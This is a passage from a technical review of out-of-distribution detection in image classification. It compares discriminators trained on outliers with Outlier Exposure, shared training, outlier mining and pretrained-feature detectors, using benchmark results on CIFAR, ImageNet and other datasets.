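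With AUROC instead of FPR95, even the average favours the ordinary classifier, at 91.9% compared with 89.0% for the separate discriminator. The ordinary classifier already had an AUROC above 92% on the classrooms and the noise, so the discriminator could gain at most a few points on each. On CIFAR-100, the discriminator scored 58.6%, 31 points below the ordinary classifier's 89.6%. So the better method on average depends on the measure, and a developer couldn't tell from either average how the two methods perform on near OOD inputs.

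The separate discriminator did its training task almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.99% on new OpenImages photographs. A possible reason it failed on CIFAR-100 is that both CIFAR datasets were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, whereas OpenImages was not. A network can then separate familiar images from outliers partly by how the photographs were collected and shrunk, which doesn't help with CIFAR-100.

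The contrast was even greater with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The separate discriminator's average FPR95 was 32.5%, compared with 35.0% for Outlier Exposure and 67.6% for the ordinary classifier. But on CIFAR-10 photographs its FPR95 was 96.5% and its AUROC was 50.1%, no better than guessing. Outlier Exposure didn't help there either. Its FPR95 was 84.6%, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary classifier, and the AUROC was 76% for both. Training on OpenImages helped only on more distant data, such as house numbers, classrooms and noise.

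### Shared and separate training

The separate discriminator and the ordinary classifier were unconnected networks, while in shared training the two tasks use the same layers up to the final outputs.

For CIFAR-10, sharing layers with the classifier lowered the discriminator's FPR95 from 83.8% to 77.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.8% to 53.9% on 80 Million Tiny Images. This is probably because a discriminator trained alone relies more on shortcuts. Training on class labels makes the shared layers represent what distinguishes a frog from a bird or a truck, and the discriminator can use those features too.

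Using only maximum softmax probability, the classifier from the shared network also had a lower average FPR95 than the ordinary one (29.3% versus 53.0%), although no term in its loss lowered its confidence on outliers. But this benefit was unreliable. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the classifier from the shared network accepted 97.7% of uniform noise, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary one.

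Bitterwolf and colleagues paired the shared discriminator with the ordinary classifier to find out which part of the shared network mattered for the combined score. For CIFAR-10, this pair had an average FPR95 of 16.0%, almost the same as the fully shared network's 16.1%. Pairing the same classifier with the separate discriminator gave a worse result, 21.4%. The main benefit of sharing for detection is therefore a better discriminator, so a team that can't change its existing classifier could still train a second network on both tasks and use its discriminator output.

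For CIFAR-100, adding the ordinary classifier's confidence to the separate discriminator raised the average FPR95 from 32.5% to 41.9%. FPR95 fell from 96.5% to 81.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs but rose from 14.3% to 69.4% on SVHN, because the ordinary classifier often assigns high confidence to house numbers and this partly carries over to the combined score. With shared training, the combined score's average was 33.1%.

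Combining the classifier with the separate discriminator barely helped on near OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the combined score accepted 60.0% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 60.4% for the classifier alone.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also credit shared training with better classification, but accuracy rose only from 95.16% to 95.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 77.35% on CIFAR-100. When they repeated the shared training five times, accuracy averaged 95.21% on CIFAR-10 and 77.11% on CIFAR-100, so the apparent gain may be due to chance.

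### Training with few labels

Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of only every tenth training photograph to measure how much a discriminator gains from unlabelled familiar images. The shared network used the 5,000 labelled photographs to learn classification and all 50,000 to learn discrimination, while Outlier Exposure used only the labelled ones. The training outliers again came from OpenImages.

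| Familiar data | Measure | Outlier Exposure | Shared discriminator | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification accuracy | 72.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average FPR95 | 86.4% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 | 86.5% | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification accuracy | 38.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average FPR95 | 80.4% | 54.9% | 70.8% |
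| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 88.6% |

The accuracies of the last two detectors are equal because they use the same network. The combined score here is s2 instead of s3.

Accuracy rose by about 14 points on both datasets, far more than the small differences with full labels. The unlabelled photographs therefore clearly helped the classifier here, as well as the detector. For CIFAR-100, the discriminator alone had a much better average than the combined score, probably because a classifier that is right only half the time adds a lot of noise. Near OOD detection remained poor, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, every method accepted nearly 90% or more of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

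The experiment gives the shared network ten times as many familiar images, so it shows the value of being able to use the extra images. It does not show that a discriminator is better with equal data. Other methods might also use these images. For instance, the energy penalty on familiar examples doesn't require class labels, but this experiment did not include energy fine-tuning. Another reasonable comparison would be a classifier that first predicted labels for the unlabelled photographs.

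### How much the method matters

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the main comparison in other settings, including one that used 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. They used this dataset despite its withdrawal so they could compare their results with earlier work. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the shared discriminator had an average FPR95 of 7.6%, compared with 8.3% for Outlier Exposure. It accepted 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, slightly fewer than Outlier Exposure at 26.1% and far fewer than the 77.5% it accepted after training on OpenImages. These experiments also left out one kind of random alteration to the training images, but the change of outliers is the more likely cause of so large a drop.

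Another setting used larger photographs from ImageNet. The familiar data were nine broad classes of animals, and the training outliers were the other ImageNet classes. Average FPR95 was 36.7% for the ordinary classifier, 4.3% for Outlier Exposure and 2.7% for the shared discriminator. Most of the difference between the last two came from photographs of flowers. Outlier Exposure accepted 21.1% of these as familiar, and the discriminator accepted 10.1%. Outlier Exposure had a slightly higher average AUROC than the discriminator, 98.8% compared with 98.3%.

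The methods that used outliers had very similar averages over five settings: 19.5% for Outlier Exposure, 19.3% for a background class, 18.9% for the shared discriminator and 18.4% for the combined score. The ordinary classifier averaged 60.8%. No method was best in every setting.

The weight on the outlier term sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and OpenImages as the outliers, raising this weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 52.4% to 35.0%. At a weight of 1, Outlier Exposure, the background class and the shared detectors all had an average FPR95 between 31% and 35%. A study that tuned its own method but left its competitors at a poor setting could easily find a larger difference than those between these three methods.

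Some differences persist across training runs. For CIFAR-10 with OpenImages, five runs gave an average FPR95 of 15.5% for Outlier Exposure, 16.4% for the combined score and 20.5% for the shared discriminator alone. The standard deviations were at most half a percentage point, so the discriminator's disadvantage in this setting seems real. It came almost entirely from CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images.

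### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies got different results with discriminators for CIFAR-10, perhaps because they used different training outliers. Nandy and colleagues used CIFAR-100, so their discriminator had to learn the difference between the ten familiar classes and other objects photographed in much the same way. Its AUROC was at least 98.8% on four of its five test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their separate discriminator with OpenImages as the outliers, and it did worse than an ordinary classifier on average. Its hardest test set was CIFAR-100.

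In both studies, the separate discriminator failed when the distinction it learned in training did not apply to the test images. A texture is not one of the CIFAR-10 classes, and a CIFAR-100 photograph doesn't look as if it came from OpenImages. Outlier Exposure did much better with the same training outliers, with an AUROC of 79.7% against 65.4% on Textures and an FPR95 of 54.1% against 83.8% on CIFAR-100. Learning the classes seems to provide some protection when the training outliers poorly represent the test images. On SVHN, however, the separate discriminator did better, accepting fewer images than Outlier Exposure for both CIFAR-10 (6.2% against 9.6%) and CIFAR-100 (14.3% against 47.4%).

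This evidence supports shared training more strongly than it supports either approach alone. However, both studies tested separate discriminators only on 32-by-32-pixel images, since the ImageNet experiment included only shared discriminators.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Neither study seems to have a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. Recent comparisons mostly cover uncertainty methods or methods that combine the two approaches, and leave out the separate discriminator.

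*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) measured how the classifier's loss affects OOD detection and reported results on near and far OOD data separately. On CIFAR-10, the choice of loss made little difference on near data, with AUROCs between 87.9% and 88.9% for the four losses tested. It mattered more on datasets with more classes. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a loss that compares each image with a typical example of each class reached 80.8% on near data, while triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart, reached 74.4%. On CIFAR-100, triplet loss was three points worse than the typical-example loss on near data but slightly better on far data.

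Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods on images that many people had labelled. They used the spread of the human labels to estimate each classifier's regret, which is how much worse its prediction was than the best possible one. Methods that ranked near the top for OOD detection could rank near the bottom for identifying regret. A discriminator that performs best in an OOD comparison may likewise be no help in finding familiar images on which more training data would improve the classifier.

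*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), the closest recent counterpart to the two image studies, compares Outlier Exposure with an added outlier class in plant disease recognition. It describes the added class as a kind of upper bound on what is possible when the outliers are known and labelled in advance. This is compatible with Nandy and colleagues' finding that a discriminator is not always an upper bound, because they tested on unseen outliers.

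The plant study also had to start the two methods from different networks. Outlier Exposure fine-tuned the existing disease classifier at a low learning rate. The other method adds a class, which would have disrupted that classifier's features, so its training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Any difference in detection could therefore come partly from the starting network. Outlier Exposure does have the practical advantage of letting a team keep a working classifier.

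*MARVEL* (2026) uses shared training for datasets in which some classes have far more examples than others. Its several classifiers already have an extra class for outliers, but the boundary of that class also depends on how the known classes compete with one another, so *MARVEL* adds a discriminator. The discriminator is a single layer on top of the shared features. The paper argues that one layer is enough because balancing familiar images and outliers in each training batch makes the binary task simple.

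## How the choice of training outliers decides what is detected

The comparisons in the previous section mostly changed the method and kept the training outliers fixed. Two groups changed the outliers instead and reached nearly opposite conclusions about the plain discriminator. One found that the discriminator recognized its training outliers almost perfectly but detected other outliers poorly. The other found that it beat detectors designed specially for the task, even when its training outliers were only a few hundred random photographs.

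### The three-dataset test

Shafaei and colleagues run their three-dataset test in three steps:

1. They train a model on the familiar data, for example a CIFAR-10 classifier.
2. They fit the detector to familiar images and one set of training outliers. For the maximum softmax probability, this only means choosing a threshold. For a discriminator, it means training a whole network.
3. They test the detector on new familiar images and outliers from the third dataset, giving both groups equal weight.

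Each method is scored by its accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Six image collections served in turn as the familiar data, from small pictures of handwritten digits to the 96-by-96-pixel photographs of STL-10. The outliers came from the other collections, a set of typeface letters, and two kinds of random noise. This gave 308 compatible triplets for each method.

The discriminator was nearly perfect on new images from the two datasets it had trained on, usually after only a few passes through the data. On the third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with either of two network designs. If it accepted all the familiar images, 68% accuracy means it caught only 36% of the unseen outliers.

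Methods that can fit the training outliers more closely generally lost the most accuracy on the third dataset. A softmax threshold is a single number, so it can't hold much information about the training outliers. ODIN, the adjustable version of the softmax score, did best overall, although here it was tuned using only the training outliers.

No method did well on the larger or more varied photographs, where average accuracies ranged from about 60% to 78%. The discriminator's 68% isn't directly comparable with that range because it also includes the easier datasets. Ensembles did worse than Monte Carlo dropout, and a simple classifier fitted to the logits did better than either. The distance to the nearest training image in raw pixels also beat the softmax threshold and the ensemble on average, although it was close to guessing on high-dimensional photographs.

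Both the size of the images and the variety of the familiar data mattered. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, but most methods did much worse when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. Shafaei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 about as difficult as the datasets of larger photographs.

The researchers' choice of training outliers put the discriminator at a disadvantage. Judging by the numbers of datasets and triplets, about a quarter of the triplets used random noise as the training outliers, and a discriminator learns very little about photographs from noise. In others, it learned to separate photographs from digits or pictures of clothing. The researchers recommend making training outliers as varied as possible, but their test used outliers from only one dataset at a time.

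### One familiar class and random photographs

Liznerski and colleagues studied anomaly detection, where the familiar data have no class labels. In their main test, one class is familiar and all the others are anomalies. For example, a detector trains on CIFAR-10 ships and must then pick out airplanes, frogs and other non-ships. Researchers had usually assumed that this requires a special method, because no collection of anomalies can represent everything that isn't a ship.

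They instead trained an ordinary discriminator to separate the familiar class from random photographs. For CIFAR-10, the random photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with all CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images removed. For a 30-class subset of ImageNet, they came from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, with the 1,000 standard classes removed. The ImageNet test is stricter about keeping the test outliers unseen because it excludes whole classes, while removing the CIFAR images from a collection may leave other photographs of airplanes and frogs.

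The table gives the average AUROC of detectors trained from scratch. It omits detectors built on pretrained networks, some of which did better even without outliers. The radial discriminator accepts inputs that fall inside a ball in feature space. For the last three datasets, the only detector the researchers trained from scratch without outliers was radial.

| Familiar class comes from | Best detector trained from scratch without outliers | Radial discriminator | Standard discriminator |
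|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.6% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 200 bird species | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| 47 kinds of texture | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten kinds of clothing (small grayscale images) | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% |

Among these detectors, the standard discriminator was best or nearly best on every dataset, although the differences between the two discriminators were small. Random photographs helped less with textures and with birds, where the anomalies are other bird species, and hardly at all with clothing images.

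An earlier paper reported an AUROC of only 56.1% on the ImageNet test for a similar classifier trained with random photographs as outliers. Liznerski and colleagues got 97.5% with their own version and could not explain the difference, because the original code wasn't public. A discriminator's poor result may therefore be due as much to how it was trained as to the limits of the method.

### A few outliers, or only one

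The same group then reduced the number of outliers. With very few, the radial discriminator was better, as expected from its built-in assumption that familiar inputs lie close together. The standard discriminator overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet and the birds. With about 256 random photographs as outliers, the standard discriminator beat the best earlier detector's 91.6% on ImageNet. On small grayscale images of digits and clothing, however, it needed many outliers to compete, while the radial one did well with a single outlier.

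To find out how much one outlier can help or harm, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single training image for each class. Their evolutionary algorithm started with 64 random images, then repeatedly kept the more successful ones and replaced some with similar images. They trained a new network for each candidate.

| Familiar class comes from | Single training outlier | Radial discriminator | Standard discriminator |
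|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best found | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst found | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Best found | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Worst found | 39.2% | 26.3% |

The search chose images by the AUROC they produced on the test data, so these figures show how widely results can vary, not what a developer should expect. For the radial discriminator, training with the best single image worked about as well as training with 32 random ones.

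With dragonflies as the familiar class, the standard discriminator's AUROC was 84.8% with the best image and 13.6% with the worst. An AUROC far below 50% means that the detector ranks most anomalies as more familiar than the familiar images. In the example on a line, this happens to an anomaly at −10 when all the training outliers are around +8.

The worst outlier images often had colours similar to those of the familiar class. This was unexpected because other researchers had recommended outliers close to the familiar data, and Lee and colleagues had trained a network to generate them. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that such outliers may be less useful when there are very few. One outlier near the edge of the familiar data gives the classifier little information about what lies in other directions.

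The variety of training outliers mattered less than expected once there were enough images. The experiments treated a single CIFAR-10 class as normal and used photographs from a limited number of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. More outlier classes gave better results, but one was enough for good detection. For example, a network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at telling cars from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, which do not include beavers.

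### Varied familiar data and factory defects

Cars are a narrow category, so almost any feature that distinguishes them from beavers also distinguishes them from ships or frogs. This is less likely when the familiar inputs are more varied. Liznerski and colleagues tested this by reversing the roles, treating one class as anomalous and all the others as familiar. Both kinds of discriminator needed more outliers to do well. Even with the full collections of outliers, the standard discriminator's AUROC fell from 96.1% to 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.7% to 88.2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 92.0% when ships were the anomaly but only 77.0% when deer were, perhaps because horses were among the familiar classes.

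Using random photographs as training outliers helped little in finding manufacturing defects. In this test, the familiar images show undamaged products of one type, such as screws, bottles or carpet, and the anomalies show damaged ones. The standard discriminator had an average AUROC of 66% and the radial one 70%, compared with 64% for a radial detector that used no outliers. Specialized methods reach about 99%. Adding more random photographs made little difference.

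A network can tell a screw from a cat without using the screw's thread, so this training need not teach it what an undamaged thread looks like. The standard discriminator still reached 95.5% on tiles, but it scored 49.9% on metal grids, which is no better than guessing. Successful methods for this task often use artificial defects as outliers or start from a network pretrained on other images.

### Why the two studies disagree

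The results disagree partly because the studies used different measures. Shafaei and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold set with the training outliers, while Liznerski and colleagues measured ranking. A discriminator can rank every unseen outlier below the familiar images and still accept all the outliers at its threshold, which gives an AUROC of 100% but an accuracy of 50%.

If we assume that the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 96.1% corresponds roughly to an accuracy of 89% at the best possible threshold, and an accuracy of 68% to an AUROC of about 75%. The true AUROC behind the 68% could be higher, because the thresholds may have been badly placed. But the use of different measures is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

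The variety of the familiar data explains some more of the gap between 89% and 68% accuracy. Most of the familiar datasets in the three-dataset test had at least ten classes, and one had 200. When the familiar data grew from one CIFAR-10 class to nine, the discriminator's AUROC fell to 86.6%. By the same conversion, that is an accuracy of 78%, about halfway between 89% and 68%.

The outliers also differed in breadth, as one group drew on millions of varied photographs and the other used a single dataset each time. Breadth can't be the only difference that matters, because a single class of CIFAR-100 images worked well as outliers for a single CIFAR-10 class.

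The way the images were made may matter as much. CIFAR-10 was itself drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the familiar images, training outliers and test anomalies in the anomaly tests were alike in sharpness, framing and resizing. The images in the ImageNet test were similarly matched. The discriminator therefore had to use what the photographs showed. In the three-dataset test, the familiar images and outliers usually came from separate collections, so a network could tell them apart by their general appearance. The factory test is similar, because web photographs and product photographs differ in obvious ways unrelated to defects.

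### House numbers as training outliers

If training outliers are too easy to recognize, a classifier trained on the class labels might make up for what the discriminator fails to learn. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with the shared discriminator trained with only SVHN's house numbers as outliers. The table compares it with other methods, with results averaged over seven unseen test sets when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and six when CIFAR-100 was. The combined score, s2, is the discriminator's output multiplied by the classifier's top class probability.

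| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 64.6% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 63.7% | 88.4% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Shared discriminator | 73.0% | 58.5% | 82.1% | 55.6% |
| Combined score | 46.3% | 90.2% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

For CIFAR-10, combining the two outputs turned the worst detector in the table into the best. Almost all the improvement came from the classifier half of the shared network, which alone had an AUROC of 90.1% and an FPR95 of 48.4%. The discriminator had accepted every image of uniform noise, but the classifier's uncertainty gave those images low scores, so the combined score rejected all of them.

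This did not work for CIFAR-100, where the classifier in the shared network was also confident on uniform noise and the combined score accepted all of it. Its average AUROC was 4.5 points below that of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Without the noise images, the combined score's average would have been slightly higher, at 79.3% compared with 77.6%.

These results support using s2 as a precaution, as Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend, but the classifier can correct the discriminator only on inputs where the classifier has low confidence.

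### Learning the dataset instead of the content

Outliers collected from the web cause a further problem because they often include familiar classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark designed to expose this problem. The familiar dataset is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the additional training images are unlabeled images from Tiny ImageNet, some of which show familiar classes.

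The benchmark also labels images in several of the test sets as familiar or unfamiliar according to what they show, so a photograph of a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as familiar to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A detector that has learned to flag anything that looks like Tiny ImageNet will reject the photograph, which counts as an error. A test that treated the whole dataset as unfamiliar would have counted the same rejection as correct.

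With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Outlier Exposure had an average FPR95 of 50.5% and an AUROC of 88.9%. An ordinary classifier trained without Tiny ImageNet images did better, with 46.0% and 92.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to networks that focus on low-level differences between datasets and ignore image content.

Shen and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, but Outlier Exposure did far better in their tests, with an FPR95 of 13.8% and an AUROC of 97.5%. Their test sets were textures and scenes, whereas the other benchmark included CIFAR-100 and the re-sorted Tiny ImageNet. The networks and training schedules also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from style. But the comparison does show that a good average on distant test sets doesn't guarantee good detection on closer ones.

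### Selecting and making harder outliers

Training on outliers that are harder to recognize is one way to make shortcuts less useful. On the line, with outliers drawn uniformly between −15 and 15, the ideal discriminator's right boundary is at about +3.9. An outlier at +4 adds 0.59 to the loss, while one at +8 adds less than a ten-millionth. Only about 13% of the outliers fall within one unit of either boundary, and most of the others have almost no effect once the network is roughly correct.

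Researchers have tried three main ways to get more informative examples:

- **Mining** selects outliers near the current boundary from a large collection. POEM is one such method.
- **Mixing** blends a familiar image with an outlier, pixel by pixel. MixOE does this.
- **Extrapolation** alters existing outliers to create more informative ones. DivOE does this with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to make an image harder for the network.

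Shen and colleagues compared these methods with plain Outlier Exposure, taking outliers from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and from a larger version of ImageNet for ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| POEM (mining) | 17.8% | 91.0% | 67.8% | 79.4% |
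| MixOE (mixing) | 13.6% | 97.5% | 70.1% | 78.9% |
| DivOE (extrapolation) | 11.7% | 97.8% | 60.1% | 82.0% |

Only DivOE improved on plain Outlier Exposure on both datasets, lowering FPR95 by about two points on each. POEM's results were close to those of energy fine-tuning on the same data. These averages may not reflect gains on near OOD data, because most of the test sets showed textures or scenes. None of the three methods came close to the 49.5% FPR95 that Mahalanobis++ reached on ImageNet without any outliers, but all three did better than its 19.6% on CIFAR-10.

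The line also shows how harder outliers can make detection worse. Suppose mining keeps only the outliers within one unit of the boundaries at −3.9 and +3.9. Then no training outliers remain at −10 or +8. The familiar density at both points is tiny but not zero, so the formula for the ideal discriminator gives both an output of 100%. A real network might still reject them, but its training would not require it to. Adding hard outliers to a broad collection is safer than replacing the collection with them.

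Mixing has a different weakness, which is that some blends fall among familiar inputs. An equal blend of a familiar input at +2 and an outlier at +8 falls at +5, just outside the familiar region, where an extra example is useful. But if the familiar input is at −2, the blend falls at +3, which is a typical input from class B. Training the detector to treat that point as even partly unfamiliar would lower its scores for inputs it should accept. It is less clear whether blends of photographs also fall in familiar regions, since the average of two photographs usually looks like neither.

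Some methods generate outliers instead of collecting them. Peng and colleagues describe one that fits a distribution to the features of each familiar class and samples from its sparse edges. Shen and colleagues mention another that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make photorealistic images of outliers. The outliers these methods generate depend on what the classifier's features or the image generator can represent. If a classifier ignores scratches on a screw, sampling from the edges of its feature distributions is unlikely to produce an example of a scratched screw.

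### Unlabelled inputs that include familiar ones

The new inputs that a system receives in use are an obvious source of realistic outliers, but most of them may be familiar, and nobody has labelled which ones are not. A web collection that contains some familiar classes poses the same problem.

In theory, a discriminator doesn't need anyone to remove the familiar inputs first. Let π be the share of unfamiliar inputs in the unlabelled collection. Its density at x is

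(1 − π) p(x|in) + π p(x|out).

If we train a discriminator to separate known familiar examples from this mixture, it learns the ratio of the familiar density to the mixture's density. With r = p(x|in)/p(x|out), that ratio equals

r / ((1 − π) r + π).

This increases with r as long as π is above zero, so an ideal discriminator trained on the unsorted mixture ranks inputs in the same order as one trained on pure outliers.

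The differences between outputs become very small, which is a problem in practice. With equally many examples on each side, inputs with density ratios of 6 and 1.6 get outputs of 86% and 62%, but these fall to 52.2% and 51.0% if only 10% of the unlabelled inputs are unfamiliar. The order is the same, but a network trained on limited data could easily get it wrong.

Mixing in familiar images is also a problem for Outlier Exposure, because the method trains the classifier to be unsure about everything in the outlier collection, including the dogs and trucks. Peng and colleagues therefore sort the unlabelled images during training. Their method, PSA (predictive sample assignment), first trains on the labelled familiar images for 30 passes and then computes the energy score of every image. For CIFAR-10, it divides the unlabelled images into three groups:

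- Images that score above 90% of the labelled ones join the familiar data, with the classifier's prediction as their label.
- Images that score below the lowest 30% of the labelled ones serve as outliers.
- Training ignores the images in between.

A second round of training starts with the final groups. PSA also adds a loss that pulls together the features of images in the same class and treats all selected outliers as one extra class.

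With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, PSA averaged an FPR95 of 13.1%, against 22.8% for the best earlier method designed for this benchmark and 50.5% for Outlier Exposure without sorting. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 60.4% for PSA, 76.9% for the same earlier method and 80.1% for Outlier Exposure. One of the six test sets was Tiny ImageNet, the source of the unlabelled training images, so the test outliers were not all from unseen datasets.

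Leaving out the uncertain images was important to the method. When Peng and colleagues assigned every unlabelled image to one of the other two groups, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 20.5%. Bad thresholds did much more harm. When they treated images above the 60th percentile as familiar and only the lowest 2% as outliers, FPR95 was 87.4%, compared with 46.0% for a classifier trained without unlabelled images. Developers would need some labelled outliers to notice such a failure before putting the system into use.

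Sorting by the classifier's own score also reinforces its confident mistakes. An outlier that the classifier confidently mistakes for a truck gets a high energy score and is added to the familiar data as a truck. In theory, a discriminator trained on the unsorted mixture would avoid this problem, but Peng and colleagues did not test one.

### What can be guaranteed

Theorists study when OOD detection is learnable, meaning when a detector can approach the best possible performance as its training data grow. It isn't always learnable. Suppose a detector for the example on a line has unlimited familiar data and unlimited training outliers around +8, but the unseen outliers may be of any kind. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, the detector should flag that interval. But about 6% of familiar inputs also fall there, so if no such outliers appear, flagging the interval rejects those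 inputs with no benefit. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method can learn from them whether to flag the interval.

Learning therefore requires some restriction on the unseen outliers, such as assuming that they never fall where familiar inputs do. Under that assumption, a detector that accepts exactly the familiar region makes no mistakes, whatever the outliers are. For photographs, the edge of that region is hard to find from a limited number of examples.

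Another possibility is to assume that the training outliers cover those met in use, at least thinly. Suppose a share c of the training outliers comes from the same distribution as the outliers in use, and the detector accepts a share a of new examples from the whole training source. Even if every one of its errors falls in that part, the share it accepts in use can be at most

a / c.

For example, if 1% of the training source resembles the outliers in use and the detector accepts 0.1% of the source, it will accept at most 10% of the outliers in use. If it accepts 1% of the source, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound applies to both discriminators and uncertainty scores. It explains why broad collections help, and why a detector must be extremely accurate on a broad collection before we can infer much about its accuracy on any one kind of outlier.

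The bound can also be used in reverse, to check whether a collection covered a given kind of outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate discriminator on CIFAR-10 and OpenImages. It accepted fewer than 0.01% of new OpenImages photographs but 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, so at most about one OpenImages photograph in 8,000 can have come from a distribution like that of CIFAR-100. OpenImages has nearly nine million photographs and probably shows most of the same objects, which suggests that the gap in coverage was in how the pictures looked. Developers who collect their own outliers may therefore benefit more from using the same camera and processing as for the familiar images than from collecting millions of photographs from elsewhere.

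## Detectors built on the features of pretrained models

Most of the discriminators described so far learned their own features from the familiar images and the training outliers, so uninformative outliers led to poor features. Developers now often start with a network pretrained on millions of images or a large collection of text. This network turns each input into features useful for many tasks, and both kinds of detector can use the same features.

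The discriminator can then be very small. Developers run the familiar examples and the training outliers through the pretrained network, store the features z, and fit only one final layer,

q = σ(w·z + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training changes only the weights w and the offset b. With 768 features, that is 769 numbers, compared with many millions in the network itself. A few outliers may be enough because the layer only has to find a direction in which they differ from familiar inputs. The Mahalanobis distance also uses z, so the two approaches now differ only in the rule they apply to the features and in whether outliers helped to choose it.

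A linear layer can't always separate familiar inputs from outliers. If the only feature on the example line is x itself and the training outliers are uniform on [−15, 15], familiar inputs and outliers are both spread symmetrically around 0, so the best linear layer has a weight of 0 and gives every input the same output. The flexible discriminator got all three test points right with the same data. Li, Lu and colleagues also used a linear layer for their imperfect oracle, which they fitted to frozen ImageNet features.

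### A few outliers for a vision transformer

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) compared both kinds of detector on the features of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network was pretrained on the full version of ImageNet, which has more than 20,000 classes. They fine-tuned it on one CIFAR dataset and used the other as the outliers. Their linear layer had an output for each familiar class and each outlier class, and they scored an input by the total probability of the familiar classes. This made the layer a discriminator with the background class split into several parts.

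| Detector | Training outliers per class | AUROC, CIFAR-100 familiar | AUROC, CIFAR-10 familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0 | 92.1% | 97.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Linear layer | 1 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Linear layer | 10 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Linear layer | 100 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the best earlier result was about 85%. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate discriminator from scratch with nearly nine million outliers, but it reached only 50.1%. With pretrained features, ten outlier images (one per CIFAR-10 class) lowered the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%.

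However, those ten images came from the same classes as the test outliers. The result shows that a team can cover a kind of outlier it already knows about with only a few images, but it is weak evidence about unseen kinds. Fort and colleagues intended the method for known kinds, for example when a team retrains its detector each time it discovers a new kind of outlier.

Good features mattered more than the outliers. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the linear layer reached 88.7% with one outlier per class and 95.7% with ten, both below the 96.2% that the Mahalanobis distance achieved on the fine-tuned network with no outliers.

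Detection performance also varied with the choice of pretrained network. A large convolutional network pretrained on the same data classified CIFAR-100 about as accurately as the transformer, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was only 90.1%. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels and stopped early to give it similar accuracy.

Some of the remaining errors stemmed from the datasets rather than the detector. The CIFAR-10 images that scored as most similar to CIFAR-100 included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". When the researchers tried to pick out CIFAR-10 images by eye from a mixture of the two datasets, they reached an AUROC of about 96%.

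### Detectors made from class names

CLIP is a pretrained model with one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar features. It can classify an image by comparing the image's features with those of the class names.

Fort and colleagues represented outliers by name instead of by example. They gave CLIP the names of the familiar classes and the outlier classes, and used the total probability of the familiar classes as the score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 69.5% to 94.7%. With SVHN images as the outliers, adding the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. The added names must describe the outliers, though. When they instead added "the opposite of" each CIFAR-100 name, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 61.4%.

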